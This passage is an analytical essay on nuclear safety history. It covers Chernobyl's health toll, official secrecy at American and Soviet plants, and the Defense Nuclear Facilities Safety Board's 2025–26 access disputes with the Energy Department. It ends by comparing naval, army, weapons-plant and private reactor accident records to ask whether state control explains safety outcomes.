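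Two workers died on the first day at Chernobyl, and 28 workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. Estimates of the wider toll depend on whether researchers count identified deaths or calculate how many cancers to expect from the radiation. A 2005 United Nations study attributed fewer than 50 deaths directly to radiation and expected about 4,000 in the long run among the most exposed groups. In 2006, Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues predicted about 41,000 extra cancers across Europe by 2065. Several hundred million people in Europe will get cancer from other causes in that time, so no one could confirm an increase that small by counting cases.

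Greenpeace estimated that Chernobyl caused 200,000 deaths between 1990 and 2004. Ukraine's health ministry has suggested that 20,000 liquidators (cleanup workers) die every year of illnesses related to Chernobyl. At that rate all 600,000 liquidators would have died within 30 years, so the figure probably includes many deaths from other causes. Liquidators who worked near the plant in 1986 received an average of about 0.17 sieverts. If radiation carried the same risk for them as Preston found among residents of the Urals, that dose would raise their rate of death from solid cancers by about 10 percent.

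Chernobyl's clearest effect on public health is thyroid cancer in people exposed as children. The UN's radiation committee reported in 2018 that about 19,000 cases had appeared in the affected regions by 2015, and attributed roughly a quarter of them to the accident. Most patients survive this cancer. Much of the dose came from iodine-131 in milk during the first weeks, as it had at Hanford, so a prompt warning against local milk would have prevented some of these cases. Secrecy also made the toll harder to measure, because the KGB's list of classified information included radiation doses and rates of illness.

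### Secrecy at American plants

The Atomic Energy Commission also classified information to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood, an Army officer at the commission, ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". That year an official at Oak Ridge wrote that many papers did not endanger security but worried the commission's insurance branch. His examples included those on contaminated soil and water around the plants and on hazards to employees. A presidential committee published both documents in the 1990s.

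Residents near American plants waited about as long for the facts as those near Mayak. The Soviet government acknowledged Kyshtym after 32 years, and Hanford's neighbors learned of the Green Run after 37. The American government also withheld information from people who needed it for their work, such as Sandia's weapon safety engineers. The main difference was that Americans could demand the records. Residents and journalists forced the release of the Hanford documents, and in 1977 the CIA had to release some of its files on Kyshtym under the Freedom of Information Act.

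### When secrecy was justified

Some secrecy had a good military reason, because hiding the designs of bombs and plants slowed rivals down. Soviet spies had obtained American bomb designs during the war, and Soran and Stillman thought Mayak's chemical plant resembled American ones so closely that its builders must have used American plans.

The same argument applies to some figures on radioactive releases, at least for a while. Gases from a plutonium plant can reveal how much fuel it is processing. In the 1940s, publishing Hanford's daily iodine releases might have helped the Soviet Union estimate the size of the American arsenal. But officials could have recommended stored or imported milk without giving any figures, and old release data had little military value by the 1970s.

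The military argument for keeping Kyshtym secret weakened once the CIA knew about the accident, because the people who remained uninformed were mostly Soviet citizens. The argument hardly applies to Chernobyl, a civilian power station whose control-rod flaw was of no use to an enemy. The KGB's list of classified information about Chernobyl included a few items with possible military value, such as new decontamination methods, but most of it concerned causes, radiation doses and illness.

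Officials also defended secrecy as a way to prevent panic. Openness has drawbacks. Swedish authorities published what they knew about Chernobyl's fallout, but many people were dissatisfied because the figures changed and the units were confusing. Still, the authorities could measure radioactivity in food, restrict some products and explain why.

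## Independent oversight of the US weapons plants

Oversight is independent when a program's managers do not appoint, direct or pay the inspectors. Its value depends on who does appoint them, what they may see, whether they can compel changes, and whether they may publish their findings. Nobody has had the combination of powers over the government's weapons plants that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has over private reactors. The NRC's commissioners do not answer to a reactor's owner, its inspectors can enter the plant, and it can shut the reactor down and publish its reasons.

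| Who inspects | Who appoints them | What they may see | Can they compel changes? | May they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy safety offices | The Energy Secretary | Everything at the sites | Yes, if the Secretary backs them | What the department allows |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) | The President, with Senate approval | Whatever the board considers necessary for its work at defense nuclear facilities | No | Yes, except legally protected information |
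| State environment departments | State governments | Hazardous waste, including waste that is also radioactive | Yes, through permits, orders and fines | Yes |
| FBI and federal prosecutors | The President | Whatever a warrant or grand jury covers | They can charge companies and people, but not the department | What comes out in court |
| GAO | The President, from names Congress suggests | Most federal records | No | Yes |

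### Self-regulation

When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, only private reactors got an outside regulator. At the weapons plants, the officials who set production targets still wrote the safety rules and decided whether contractors had followed them.

Department of Energy officials often knew less about the weapons plants than the contractors who ran them. After the Chernobyl accident, the department asked the National Academy of Sciences to review its large reactors. In 1987 the academy's committee recommended outside review, reporting that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems.

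Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988, and the board started work in October 1989, according to its *Agency Financial Report* (2026). By the time Congress acted, the public had learned about the mercury at Oak Ridge, the contaminated wells at Fernald and the iodine from Hanford, mostly through residents, journalists and lawsuits. The board has five seats. Its engineers review safety standards, inspect the sites and investigate problems. The board sends recommendations to the Energy Secretary, who must answer them publicly but can reject them.

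With an advisory board, one official remains responsible for both production and safety, as Rickover was at Naval Reactors, and outsiders cannot halt weapons work that the President considers urgent. But the department can also refuse to fix a hazard. The board's mission statement still describes the Secretary as "operator and regulator" of the sites. Congress let the department keep regulating itself, but no longer in private.

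The Department of Energy came close to giving up regulation of its own nuclear safety in the 1990s. In 1995 an advisory committee recommended outside regulation of nearly all the department's nuclear safety, and the department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried this at a few facilities. The NRC thought the trials had gone well, but the department concluded that the benefits did not justify the cost, and Energy Secretary Bill Richardson dropped the idea in 1999.

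### The Rocky Flats raid and state fines

On June 6, 1989, dozens of agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched the Rocky Flats plant for evidence of environmental crimes. They got in by arranging a meeting with managers about possible sabotage. In 1992 the plant's contractor, Rockwell International, pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine.

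Prosecutors dropped the most alarming allegation in the search warrant, that the plant had secretly burned waste at night in a supposedly closed incinerator. They also charged no individuals, although some grand jurors wanted to indict employees of both Rockwell and the department. Most of the grand jury's evidence remains sealed. Prosecutors are independent and can search a plant without its consent, but they act only after they suspect a crime, and much of what they learn stays secret.

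The raid still had large effects. That same month Energy Secretary James Watkins, a retired admiral who had served in nuclear submarines, announced reforms and began sending inspection teams to the department's sites. Plutonium work at Rocky Flats stopped late in 1989 because of safety problems. The plant never made bomb cores again, partly because the Cold War ended and the government soon needed far fewer new weapons.

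In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about Fernald, that Ohio could not fine the federal government for past violations of hazardous waste and clean water laws. Congress responded in October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which lets states fine federal sites that break hazardous waste law. The Department of Energy still regulates waste that is only radioactive, but most of the waste in Hanford's tanks is also chemically hazardous. Washington State has used its authority over such waste to obtain court-ordered deadlines, including the one that Hanford's glass plant met in October 2025.

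### What the board's advice changed

The board's advice has worked best when the department already accepted that it had a problem. When Cold War production stopped, workers left plutonium solutions, scraps and corroding reactor fuel in place. In 1994 the board recommended a schedule for putting the most dangerous material into stable forms. The department accepted the recommendation, and over the following decade it treated much of the plutonium and moved the corroding fuel out of two leaking basins near the Columbia River. Some of this work took years longer than the board had recommended.

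Responses to the board's more recent concerns have also been slow. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico has air monitors meant to detect escaping radioactivity. In May 2024 the board questioned whether they would work in air full of soot and salt. That November the department promised to collect data on their reliability. The contractor gave the board a preliminary test plan in March 2026, according to DNFSB's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). By then, 22 months after raising the issue, the board had not yet persuaded the department to improve the monitors.

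The board also wrote in June 2025 about the hoists that would carry workers out of the repository in an emergency. In a letter listing unfinished business, it called them "obsolescent" (DNFSB, 2025). Department officials briefed the board that September. The following summer, WIPP stopped placing waste underground for nearly two months, partly because of trouble with two aging hoists (ExchangeMonitor, *WIPP resumes operations after hoist failures as DOE, New Mexico talk*, 2026). These may not have been the same hoists, but the board had identified this kind of problem about a year earlier.

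When the department disagrees, the board can do little. In 2019 it recommended better protection for workers at Savannah River's tritium plant, where an earthquake followed by a fire could give people nearby large radiation doses. The department rejected the recommendation. The board could only require annual reports on the upgrades the department had chosen to make, and in April 2026 the department missed the deadline for that year's report.

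The department's own account is more favorable. Its yearly report to Congress (Department of Energy, 2026) lists work it did in response to the board's advice, such as surveying sites for problems like those the board had found in the on-site transport of nuclear material. These reports are good evidence that the advice created work for the department. It is much harder to establish whether the advice prevented accidents, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

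### The 2014 release at WIPP

On February 5, 2014, a truck caught fire underground at WIPP. Nine days later a drum of waste burst there, and some radioactive material reached the surface through the ventilation system. By March, tests had found contamination in 17 employees who had been working above ground. Peter Winokur, then the board's chairman, told New Mexico's senators that the fire had been preventable and that the first response to the release was unsatisfactory, according to Insurance Journal (2014). The workers took in only minor amounts of radioactive material, but they could have taken in less.

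The drum had come from Los Alamos, where workers had packed nitrate salts left over from plutonium processing with a wheat-based cat litter to soak up liquid. The salts and the litter can react much as the nitrate and acetate did in the Mayak tank in 1957. Specialists had recommended a mineral absorbent, but the written procedure called for an organic one.

No outside inspector caught the error before the drum burst, although the board had staff stationed at Los Alamos and New Mexico regulated the hazardous waste at both sites. A few inspectors cannot check the contents of every drum, but they can ask whether the laboratory has chemists review a change in procedure, and asking that would have been enough to catch this error.

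Outside pressure may even have contributed to the accident, since a regulator's deadline can rush managers just as a production quota does. In 2011 a wildfire came within miles of the drums at Los Alamos, and New Mexico got the department to agree to remove them by the middle of 2014. The laboratory was hurrying to meet that deadline when it packed the drum. The accident then closed WIPP, and Los Alamos missed the deadline. The state later reached a settlement with the department worth about $74 million, much of it for roads and water systems.

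### The first dispute over access

The law that created the board requires the Energy Secretary to give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. In May 2018 the department issued an order that sharply limited the board's access to contractors. Officials assured the board at a hearing that they did not mean to shut it out, but the board was not convinced, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*.

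Congress sided with the board and, in the defense act for fiscal year 2020, narrowed the Secretary's legal grounds for refusing access. GAO later found that the order had wrongly given the department the right to decide what the board needed, and the department revised it. Congress then told both agencies to put their working arrangements in writing, and they signed an agreement in February 2022.

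### From empty seats to refusals

The board's chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025, leaving two members. Since January 31, 2025, the board has had no quorum, the minimum number of members it needs for some formal actions, such as issuing a recommendation. Its inspectors kept working. On July 1, the board reported to Congress in DNFSB's *Denials of Information* (2025) that the department had refused none of the board's requests in the previous six months.

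On October 18 the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, finished his second term, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Before he left, he delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the department. Lee's term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). A President can weaken the board by leaving its seats empty, even without cutting its budget. The administration asked Congress for $45 million for the board, $3 million more than in fiscal year 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB stayed busy during fiscal 2025, report says*.

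The board's staff began to notice more unanswered requests that October. In the same period, a lapse in federal funding forced the NNSA to send most of its federal employees home while its contractors continued nuclear work. DNFSB's *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (2026) notes that this had not happened in recent history. The board had only one member, but its staff kept inspecting the contractors during the weeks when most of their usual supervisors were absent.

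In January 2026 Lee told Congress that there had been delays but still no formal refusals. By the end of the month the NNSA had removed the board's staff from a regular call in which its sites discuss safety problems, and had stopped sending them reports from its Nevada office.

In a March 10 memorandum to site managers, two senior officials, one from the NNSA and one from the department's cleanup office, told staff not to give the board draft safety rules or records of internal deliberation. If staff thought a request might be outside the board's authority, they were to provide nothing, tell the board they needed to review the request, and pass it to headquarters and the lawyers.

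Lee objected in a letter on April 29 and asked for an answer within 30 days. None came. On July 10 the DNFSB (2026) told Congress that its difficulties in getting access were the worst in its history and listed eight explicit refusals since January:

- The NNSA would not let the board's staff observe the safety call, meetings about which buildings and equipment to upgrade, or meetings to plan subcritical experiments, which test plutonium without letting a chain reaction sustain itself.
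- It stopped sending a weekly report from Y-12 and the schedule of subcritical experiments, and blacked out parts of two sets of documents from Nevada.
- It withheld the expert reviews behind its decision to exempt two projects at the Pantex plant in Texas permanently from basic nuclear safety requirements.

The most serious of these refusals concerns the Pantex exemptions, because an outside engineer can judge an exemption only by reading the technical case for it. The NNSA withheld that case as "intended strictly for internal purposes". The other refusals matter less, since the NNSA did provide the slides from the safety call, and some of the material it blacked out in Nevada probably had nothing to do with nuclear facilities.

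The department also withheld drafts of its rules. The board's staff had asked for any proposed changes to the regulation that protects workers from radiation. They had also asked for a memorandum on removing the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle from all the department's rules. That principle requires managers to reduce radiation doses below the legal limit where they reasonably can. The department neither supplied the documents nor formally refused. It had also stopped using the system through which the board and the department's own safety experts used to comment on drafts. The board could still review finished rules, but its advice would come too late to shape them.

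### The testers at Pantex

The clearest case of a missed safety review is at Pantex, where technicians assemble, repair and take apart nuclear weapons. They use electrical testers on the weapons, partly to check that safety components work. A faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive, so the testers are part of the plant's safety basis, the written analysis of hazards and controls that justifies running the plant.

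The board's staff planned to examine whether the testers were safe and asked NNSA headquarters, Pantex and Sandia for 33 documents. They met with staff at Pantex on January 28 and 29, 2026, and with Sandia on February 10. On March 11, the day after the memorandum, the NNSA paused its cooperation while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction. The agency had not announced a conclusion by July.

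The board calls this a "constructive" denial, meaning a delay so long that it amounts to a refusal. It does not count this among the eight refusals, but the delay likewise keeps the engineers from finishing the review.

The more natural reading of the law is the board's, that it may oversee the testers. A tester is plant equipment that workers use during assembly, and the board has long overseen the assembly and disassembly of weapons at Pantex while leaving their design to others. The NNSA's position has some support, because Congress excluded "the safety of atomic weapons" from the board's functions and the testers connect directly to weapons. But the next sentence of the law gives the board access to any weapon information it needs for its work.

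No public information suggests that the testers are unsafe. But the board had a separate reason to look closely at Pantex. In October 2025 it finished an investigation, prompted by workers' allegations, into quality checks on components that keep weapons safe while technicians work on them. It identified 19 ways to improve safety. The department's reply was due on April 15, 2026, and did not arrive.

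### The department's case and the board's reply

The March memorandum, which Lee attached to her letter, is the department's fullest defense. It first argues that the board is "not a regulatory body" and that its staff cannot order changes to operations. The board also has no authority over buildings that are not defense nuclear facilities, according to the memorandum, and the Secretary must keep "all decision-making and action authority as owner and operator" of the sites. Managers in the field had complained that the board's staff were asking for more than the law allowed.

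The memorandum also argues for protecting internal deliberation, which it treats as a matter of the President's and the Secretary's executive privilege. Officials may be less frank about unfinished ideas if outsiders are reading them. On this view, the board should review rules that are "currently applicable" but not drafts.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board accepts that it is an advisory body and does not claim authority over weapon design. But it says the law lets the board, not the Department of Energy, decide what information the board needs. The Secretary may refuse access to a particular person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the information for their duties, but has no general power to decide what falls within the board's jurisdiction. The 2020 amendment forbids the board to publish "deliberative process information", such as drafts, and Congress would not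 have needed to forbid this if the board had no right to see that information.

The board has the better legal argument. The department made much the same claims in 2018, and Congress changed the law in response. Congress addressed the reasonable worry about frankness by restricting what the board may publish instead of what it may see. The law also does not make the duty to cooperate depend on how many members the board has, though some of the department's career officials have said that they need not answer because the board has no quorum.

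The board is right but still does not have the documents. The law allows it to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but a lone member would be in a weak position to use either power against a cabinet department. The board can also report refusals to Congress, as it did in July. This worked after 2018, though Congress took more than a year to amend the law.

### Fewer public reports

The board places engineers at the main weapons sites, and each writes a one-page report every week. They wrote 249 of these reports in fiscal year 2025. In July 2026 the board stopped posting them, along with its monthly and technical reports, while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive information. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* quotes the announcement, which did not say how long the pause would last.

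Some sensitive details may well have been getting out, and a review is a sensible way to find them. But the pause gave the inspected agency some influence over when the board could publish, just as the board was reporting that agency to Congress. The board cannot compel anything, so it depends on publicity, and losing that hurts it more than it would hurt the NRC.

The board kept reporting safety problems, and by August it had told Congress about a June fire in a glove box (a sealed workstation) at the Los Alamos plutonium building. *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reports that this was the fourth preventable fire of its kind there since 2023, and that most of the building's glove boxes lack the required automatic fire suppression. At least some staff findings were reaching the press again by October, when ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced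 two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026) described a report written in September.

Access remained a problem. Neugeboren (2026) reported in late November on the restrictions at the Nevada site in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

### Project Velocity

On August 13, 2026, the Department of Energy announced changes to the directives that tell contractors how to run its laboratories and plants. The initiative, Project Velocity, revised 46 directives and canceled four. *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) promises "speed, discipline, and agility" along with rigorous safety standards. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the department was "removing unnecessary barriers" so that scientists and engineers could concentrate on their work.

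The department points out that Congress, GAO and the National Academies have complained for more than three decades about needless complexity in its directives. It proposes to judge contractors by their performance rather than by whether they follow each procedure. This is a serious argument, because a long rulebook can bury the few rules that prevent disasters, and staff who spend their days on paperwork have less time to inspect the plant. The department also wants more weapons sooner. According to the board, the NNSA has called for a "culture of urgency" in making plutonium pits.

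The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), an announcement for a briefing at which Connery spoke, describes the apparent purpose of the changes as weakening safety rules and oversight at the weapons plants. On November 20, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the department, asked its acting inspector general to investigate. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they argued that the changes eliminate standardized reporting of incidents and injuries and formal ways to settle disputes. They asked whether contractors had drafted any of the new language, what risk analysis the department had done, and whether saving money was the main motive.

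If they are right about the reporting, the department has weakened its own case. Serious accidents are rare, so managers have to judge contractors largely by counts of small failures. They can compare those counts only if every site records the same kinds of event in the same way. Without common records, headquarters might also miss a fault shared by several sites.

The department's own supervision has also decreased. GAO found that the NNSA had cut back its oversight of nuclear material security after losing staff, according to *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026). Judging contractors by results takes knowledgeable officials, perhaps more of them than checking procedures does. It is too early to know whether Project Velocity has made the plants less safe. The letter went to an inspector general who is part of the department, though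 the law protects the office's independence.

### New Mexico uses its permit

States depend much less on the department's cooperation. On December 4, 2026, New Mexico moved to revoke WIPP's hazardous waste permit because about 2,600 drums of radioactive waste were still at Los Alamos, many years after the 2014 deadline. It also ordered the department to provide a full inventory of the waste there and remove it by the end of 2031, according to ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026).

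Federal officials had said the drums were protected, and a contractor reported making a record 89 shipments of old waste by the end of September, about twice as many as the year before. The state's environment secretary, James Kenney, said he had negotiated with the department for much of 2026 without reaching a settlement.

Under its order, New Mexico could fine the Energy Department $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year, which is too little to matter to a department that does billions of dollars of cleanup annually. WIPP's permit gives the state more leverage, because more than a dozen sites around the country send waste there. But closing the repository would also strand the Los Alamos drums that New Mexico wants removed. For now, WIPP will stay open while the state drafts a new permit and holds public hearings.

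## Whether state control explains the record

People who cite nuclear history for or against state control tend to argue in the same form. The hopeful argument has three steps:

1. The US Navy's state-run reactor program has an excellent safety record. By April 2026 its ships had steamed more than 179 million miles, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026), with no reported reactor accident.
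2. The record is good because the state ran the program.
3. Another state-run program would therefore have a good record too.

The pessimistic argument is that the contamination around Hanford and Mayak shows that state control makes nuclear programs less safe. Both arguments rest on accurate facts, so the dispute is about whether state control explains them. State control alone cannot explain both the good and the bad records. It could still be a partial cause, for example by letting managers keep secrets or escape lawsuits.

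The best available test is to compare programs that share most of their features. If two state-run programs have very different records, something other than state control must explain the difference.

### American and Soviet submarines

The US and Soviet navies put reactors into submarines during the same arms race, under similar secrecy and with little to fear from the courts. *Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (Ølgaard, 1996) lists 16 accidents to Soviet ship reactors in 7,700 reactor-years, one of them on a civilian icebreaker, and none in 4,100 reactor-years on American, British and French ships. At the Soviet rate, the Western fleets would have had 8.5 accidents on average and about a one in 5,000 chance of having none.

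Ølgaard warns that the US Navy may have been better at avoiding publicity. But Western navies would have had to hide about eight reactor accidents to close the gap. The Russian radiation doctors Ilyin, Kochetkov and colleagues (2023) use a narrower definition and count eight severe accidents on Soviet submarines, which caused 203 cases of acute radiation sickness and 25 deaths.

On July 4, 1961, the missile submarine K-19 was on exercise in the North Atlantic when a pipe cracked in the loop that cooled one reactor's fuel. Some of Ølgaard's sources report that the builders had left out an emergency cooling system to avoid delaying the submarine. The crew welded one together from the drinking-water supply, working near the reactor for 5 to 10 minutes at a time in gas masks and raincoats. Eight men died after receiving doses that Bellona (2003) puts at 50 to 60 sieverts.

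Ilyin and colleagues instead report that the broken tube was connected to a pressure gauge, which read zero while the actual pressure was still 150 atmospheres. In their account, the crew released radioactive steam when they opened the loop to install the new cooling. If so, a second working gauge might have saved the crew. But the doctors' dose figures put only six people above 2 gray, which is hard to reconcile with eight deaths.

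The submarine K-27 had reactors cooled by molten lead and bismuth. Oxide particles formed in the metal, so the designer required crews to clean it regularly. In May 1968 commanders ordered the submarine to sea with the cleaning overdue, although its leading officers protested. On May 24 particles blocked the coolant, damaging at least a fifth of one reactor's fuel elements. Ilyin and colleagues count four deaths from radiation, while the *Database of radiological incidents and related events* from Johnston's Archive gives nine.

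On August 10, 1985, workers at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, had just refueled the submarine K-431 when they found that the reactor lid did not fit properly. They lifted it again without detaching the control rods, which came up with it. The reactor went critical, and the steam explosion killed ten people, threw a fuel element 70 to 80 meters and released about 7 million curies into the air. Workers at a northern shipyard had made a similar mistake in February 1965, when they lifted the lid of K-11's reactor too high with the rods attached.

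All five Soviet criticality accidents in Ølgaard's count happened while the reactor was shut down, and all involved human error and instruments that were missing or switched off. Secrecy may have helped the mistakes recur. An official Russian register of radiation injuries listed only five submarine accidents and 12 deaths. Ilyin and colleagues attribute these low counts to restrictions on the data at the time.

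The Soviet navy was probably more rushed, since its first nuclear submarine entered service nearly four years after Nautilus went to sea. It also kept using liquid-metal coolant, which Rickover had dropped after one submarine. Four of the nine Soviet cooling failures were in liquid-metal reactors.

The two sides' records are much closer when fires, floods and sinkings are also counted. Ølgaard finds the Western fleets only three to four times safer by that measure. The American advantage is therefore greatest in the part of the submarine that Naval Reactors controlled, which suggests that the organization mattered more than the country or the form of ownership.

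### The US Navy and the US Army

The Army's reactor program belonged to the same government as the Navy's and worked with the same AEC. *The U.S. Army's Deactivated Nuclear Power Plant Program* (Nuclear News, 2021) dates the program's operations from 1956 to 1976. Its eight small reactors could have run for at most 160 reactor-years in that time, yet one of them, SL-1, exploded and killed three men. At one accident per 2,500 reactor-years, the upper bound for the Navy's rate, the Army would have had at most about a 6 percent chance of any accident.

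Ernest Graves, later the general to whom Sandia complained about unsafe bombs, worked on the Army's first nuclear plant, at Fort Belvoir in Virginia. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Ernest Graves*, he recalls that Rickover "never hesitated to spend money if it was important" for performance or safety. The Army, by contrast, wanted to show that a reactor could compete with diesel generators, so it gave the Belvoir contract to the lowest bidder. When Graves arrived and began asking how a crew would run the plant, the design was "pretty well frozen", he says in the U.S. Army's *Pioneer in military use of nuclear power provides insight on facility*. The plant ended up needing 18 to 20 people.

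Cost-cutting is a plausible explanation for the Army's worse record, but it does not fit the SL-1 accident well. The Belvoir plant never had a similar accident, and a government laboratory, not a low bidder, designed SL-1.

The SL-1 investigators put more weight on divided responsibility. They found that the AEC had not clearly assigned continuing safety appraisals and inspections, and thought that a clear assignment might have prevented the accident, according to Idaho National Laboratory. Commissioner Robert Wilson told Congress that the contractor had let unqualified people make operating decisions, and that independent groups should regularly appraise every reactor (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024). The Navy's program had no such gap, because a single office under Rickover handled both the Navy's and the AEC's responsibilities (U.S. Naval Institute, *Passing Rickover's Muster*).

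The contractor does not explain the difference either. Combustion Engineering built the Navy's prototype reactor in Windsor, Connecticut, and had no fatal accident in its work for the Navy. It did have one at SL-1, which it operated for a different government customer.

### Hanford and Mayak

Mayak's builders apparently modeled it on Hanford. Both plants made plutonium for a state, in secret and at great speed.

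| | Hanford | Mayak |
|---|---|---|
| First reactor started | 1944 | 1948 |
| Main release to the air | 740,000 curies of iodine-131, mostly before 1948 | 2 million curies of mixed isotopes beyond the site, in the 1957 explosion |
| Releases to the river | Reactor cooling water, with mostly short-lived isotopes | 2.7 million curies of waste from 1949 to 1956 |
| Waste in soil or open water | Over 100 million gallons of tank waste drained into the ground | 120 million curies in Lake Karachay by 1990 |
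| Dose to heavily exposed neighbors | About 2.35 gray to the thyroid of a young child at Ringold | About 1.4 sieverts on average in Metlino, and 0.24 in Muslyumovo |
| Average worker's total dose | About 0.02 gray (US, British and French nuclear workers combined) | About 0.4 gray |

The doses to neighbors of Hanford and Mayak can't be compared directly, because the Hanford figure is for the thyroid alone and the Mayak figures are for the whole body. Radiation-protection rules give the thyroid 4 percent of the weight in a whole-body dose, so a thyroid dose of 2.35 gray counts as roughly 0.1 sievert. By that measure, the average resident of Metlino received about 15 times the dose of a heavily exposed child near Hanford.

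Some of this difference comes from geography, since the Columbia is a much larger river than the Techa. Some of it probably comes from how each state treated people. Cochran and colleagues report that about 70,000 inmates from 12 labor camps built Mayak.

The two plants operated under very different political systems, but both left enormous quantities of waste for later governments, which supports the pessimists. State control may have encouraged this, but a private company did something similar on a smaller scale. Nuclear Fuel Services extracted plutonium and uranium from used fuel at West Valley, New York, from 1966 to 1972 under an AEC license. It then gave up the business and left about 600,000 gallons of high-level waste for the federal and state governments to clean up. Much of the fuel had come from the government's own reactors, so West Valley is not a purely commercial case.

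### Private plants under public regulators

The accident at Three Mile Island, a privately owned power station, began on March 28, 1979, when a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The average dose to nearby residents was around 0.01 millisieverts, a tiny fraction of the dose they received from natural sources each year.

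The kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had made the same mistake, without serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed both reactors, urged the company to send its customers new instructions, but it had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Soviet officials failed RBMK operators in much the same way after the 1975 accident near Leningrad, but no state secrecy was involved in the American case.

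On September 30, 1999, workers at a private uranium plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured uranium solution from steel buckets into a tank that was too wide to be safe. The tank's limit was 2.4 kilograms of uranium, and they had added about 16 when the solution went critical. The reaction continued for about 20 hours, and two of the three workers died. The company, JCO, had started using buckets to save time, without the regulator's approval. Its customer was a state body that needed fuel for an experimental reactor, so the government was involved as both regulator and customer.

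On March 11, 2011, a tsunami about 14 meters high flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactor cores melted. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but officials attribute over 2,000 deaths to the hardships of evacuation. The owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters there and had put off building defenses. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, a conflict of interest like the AEC's.

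Another private company, Tohoku Electric, had a nuclear plant at Onagawa, closer to the earthquake. The tsunami there was about 13 meters high, but the company had built the plant nearly 15 meters above sea level, and all three reactors shut down safely. The two companies had the same regulator and the same kind of ownership, but Tohoku Electric had taken tsunamis more seriously.

American utilities responded to Three Mile Island by founding their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in 1979. Its first head, Vice Admiral Dennis Wilkinson, had been the first captain of Nautilus. Six of its first seven chief executives had experience in the Navy's nuclear program, according to the Naval Submarine League. Many hundreds of others left that program after 1979, some eager to bring Rickover's training to the civilian industry. INPO sets performance objectives and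 criteria for every plant, according to the American Nuclear Society. Its teams visit plants, watch people work and report weaknesses to senior managers, much as the Navy's examiners do aboard ships.

No American power reactor has melted down since the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. That record cannot be attributed to INPO alone, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules. INPO is also not an independent overseer, since the utilities fund it and it keeps its plant ratings confidential. Still, private companies could adopt the Navy's methods while remaining privately owned, which counts against the idea that those methods work only under state control.

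### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk, which was not run for profit, released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, later a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, wrote that workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and nobody had recorded the removal in the log, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter. His account is second-hand, but it is closer to an ordinary maintenance error than to the missed communications at nuclear sites comparable to Tokaimura.

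The government blamed contaminated meat, but Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the accident would have exposed the whole program. Sverdlovsk shows that removing commercial pressure is not enough to prevent accidents, and that a state can have a stronger motive than a company to hide one.

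### Rival explanations

Each of the usual explanations for a bad record fits some of these cases and fails in others.

| Explanation | Cases that support it | Cases that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency from an arms race | Hanford in 1945, Mayak, K-19 | Naval Reactors, Tokaimura, Fukushima |
| One manager for production and safety | Hanford, Mayak | Naval Reactors, SL-1 |
| Secrecy | Chernobyl, Sverdlovsk | Naval Reactors, Three Mile Island |
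| Legal immunity | Hanford | Naval Reactors, Fukushima |
| Too little technical knowledge at the top | US weapons plants in the 1980s | Mayak, Chernobyl |
| Short tenure | No clear case | Mayak, Chernobyl |
| Poorly understood technology | SL-1, K-27 | Tokaimura, Chazhma Bay |

Urgency explains the record better if it includes commercial pressure. JCO's workers used buckets because it was quicker, and TEPCO put off an expensive project. But Rickover's program was also built under time pressure, without such accidents, so pressure does not make them inevitable.

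Whether one manager can handle both production and safety well seems to depend on what that manager has to answer for. Hanford's managers answered for plutonium output, while Rickover had to answer for his reactors long after they went to sea. The problem at SL-1 was closer to the opposite, because no one was clearly responsible for checking safety.

Secrecy from the public and secrecy inside a program have different effects. Naval Reactors tells outsiders little but circulates reports of small faults internally. Babcock & Wilcox's valve problem involved no military secrets, yet the company failed to warn its customers. Whether warnings reach people who can act on them explains more of these cases than classification does. It does not explain Fukushima, where TEPCO had the warning and did not act in time.

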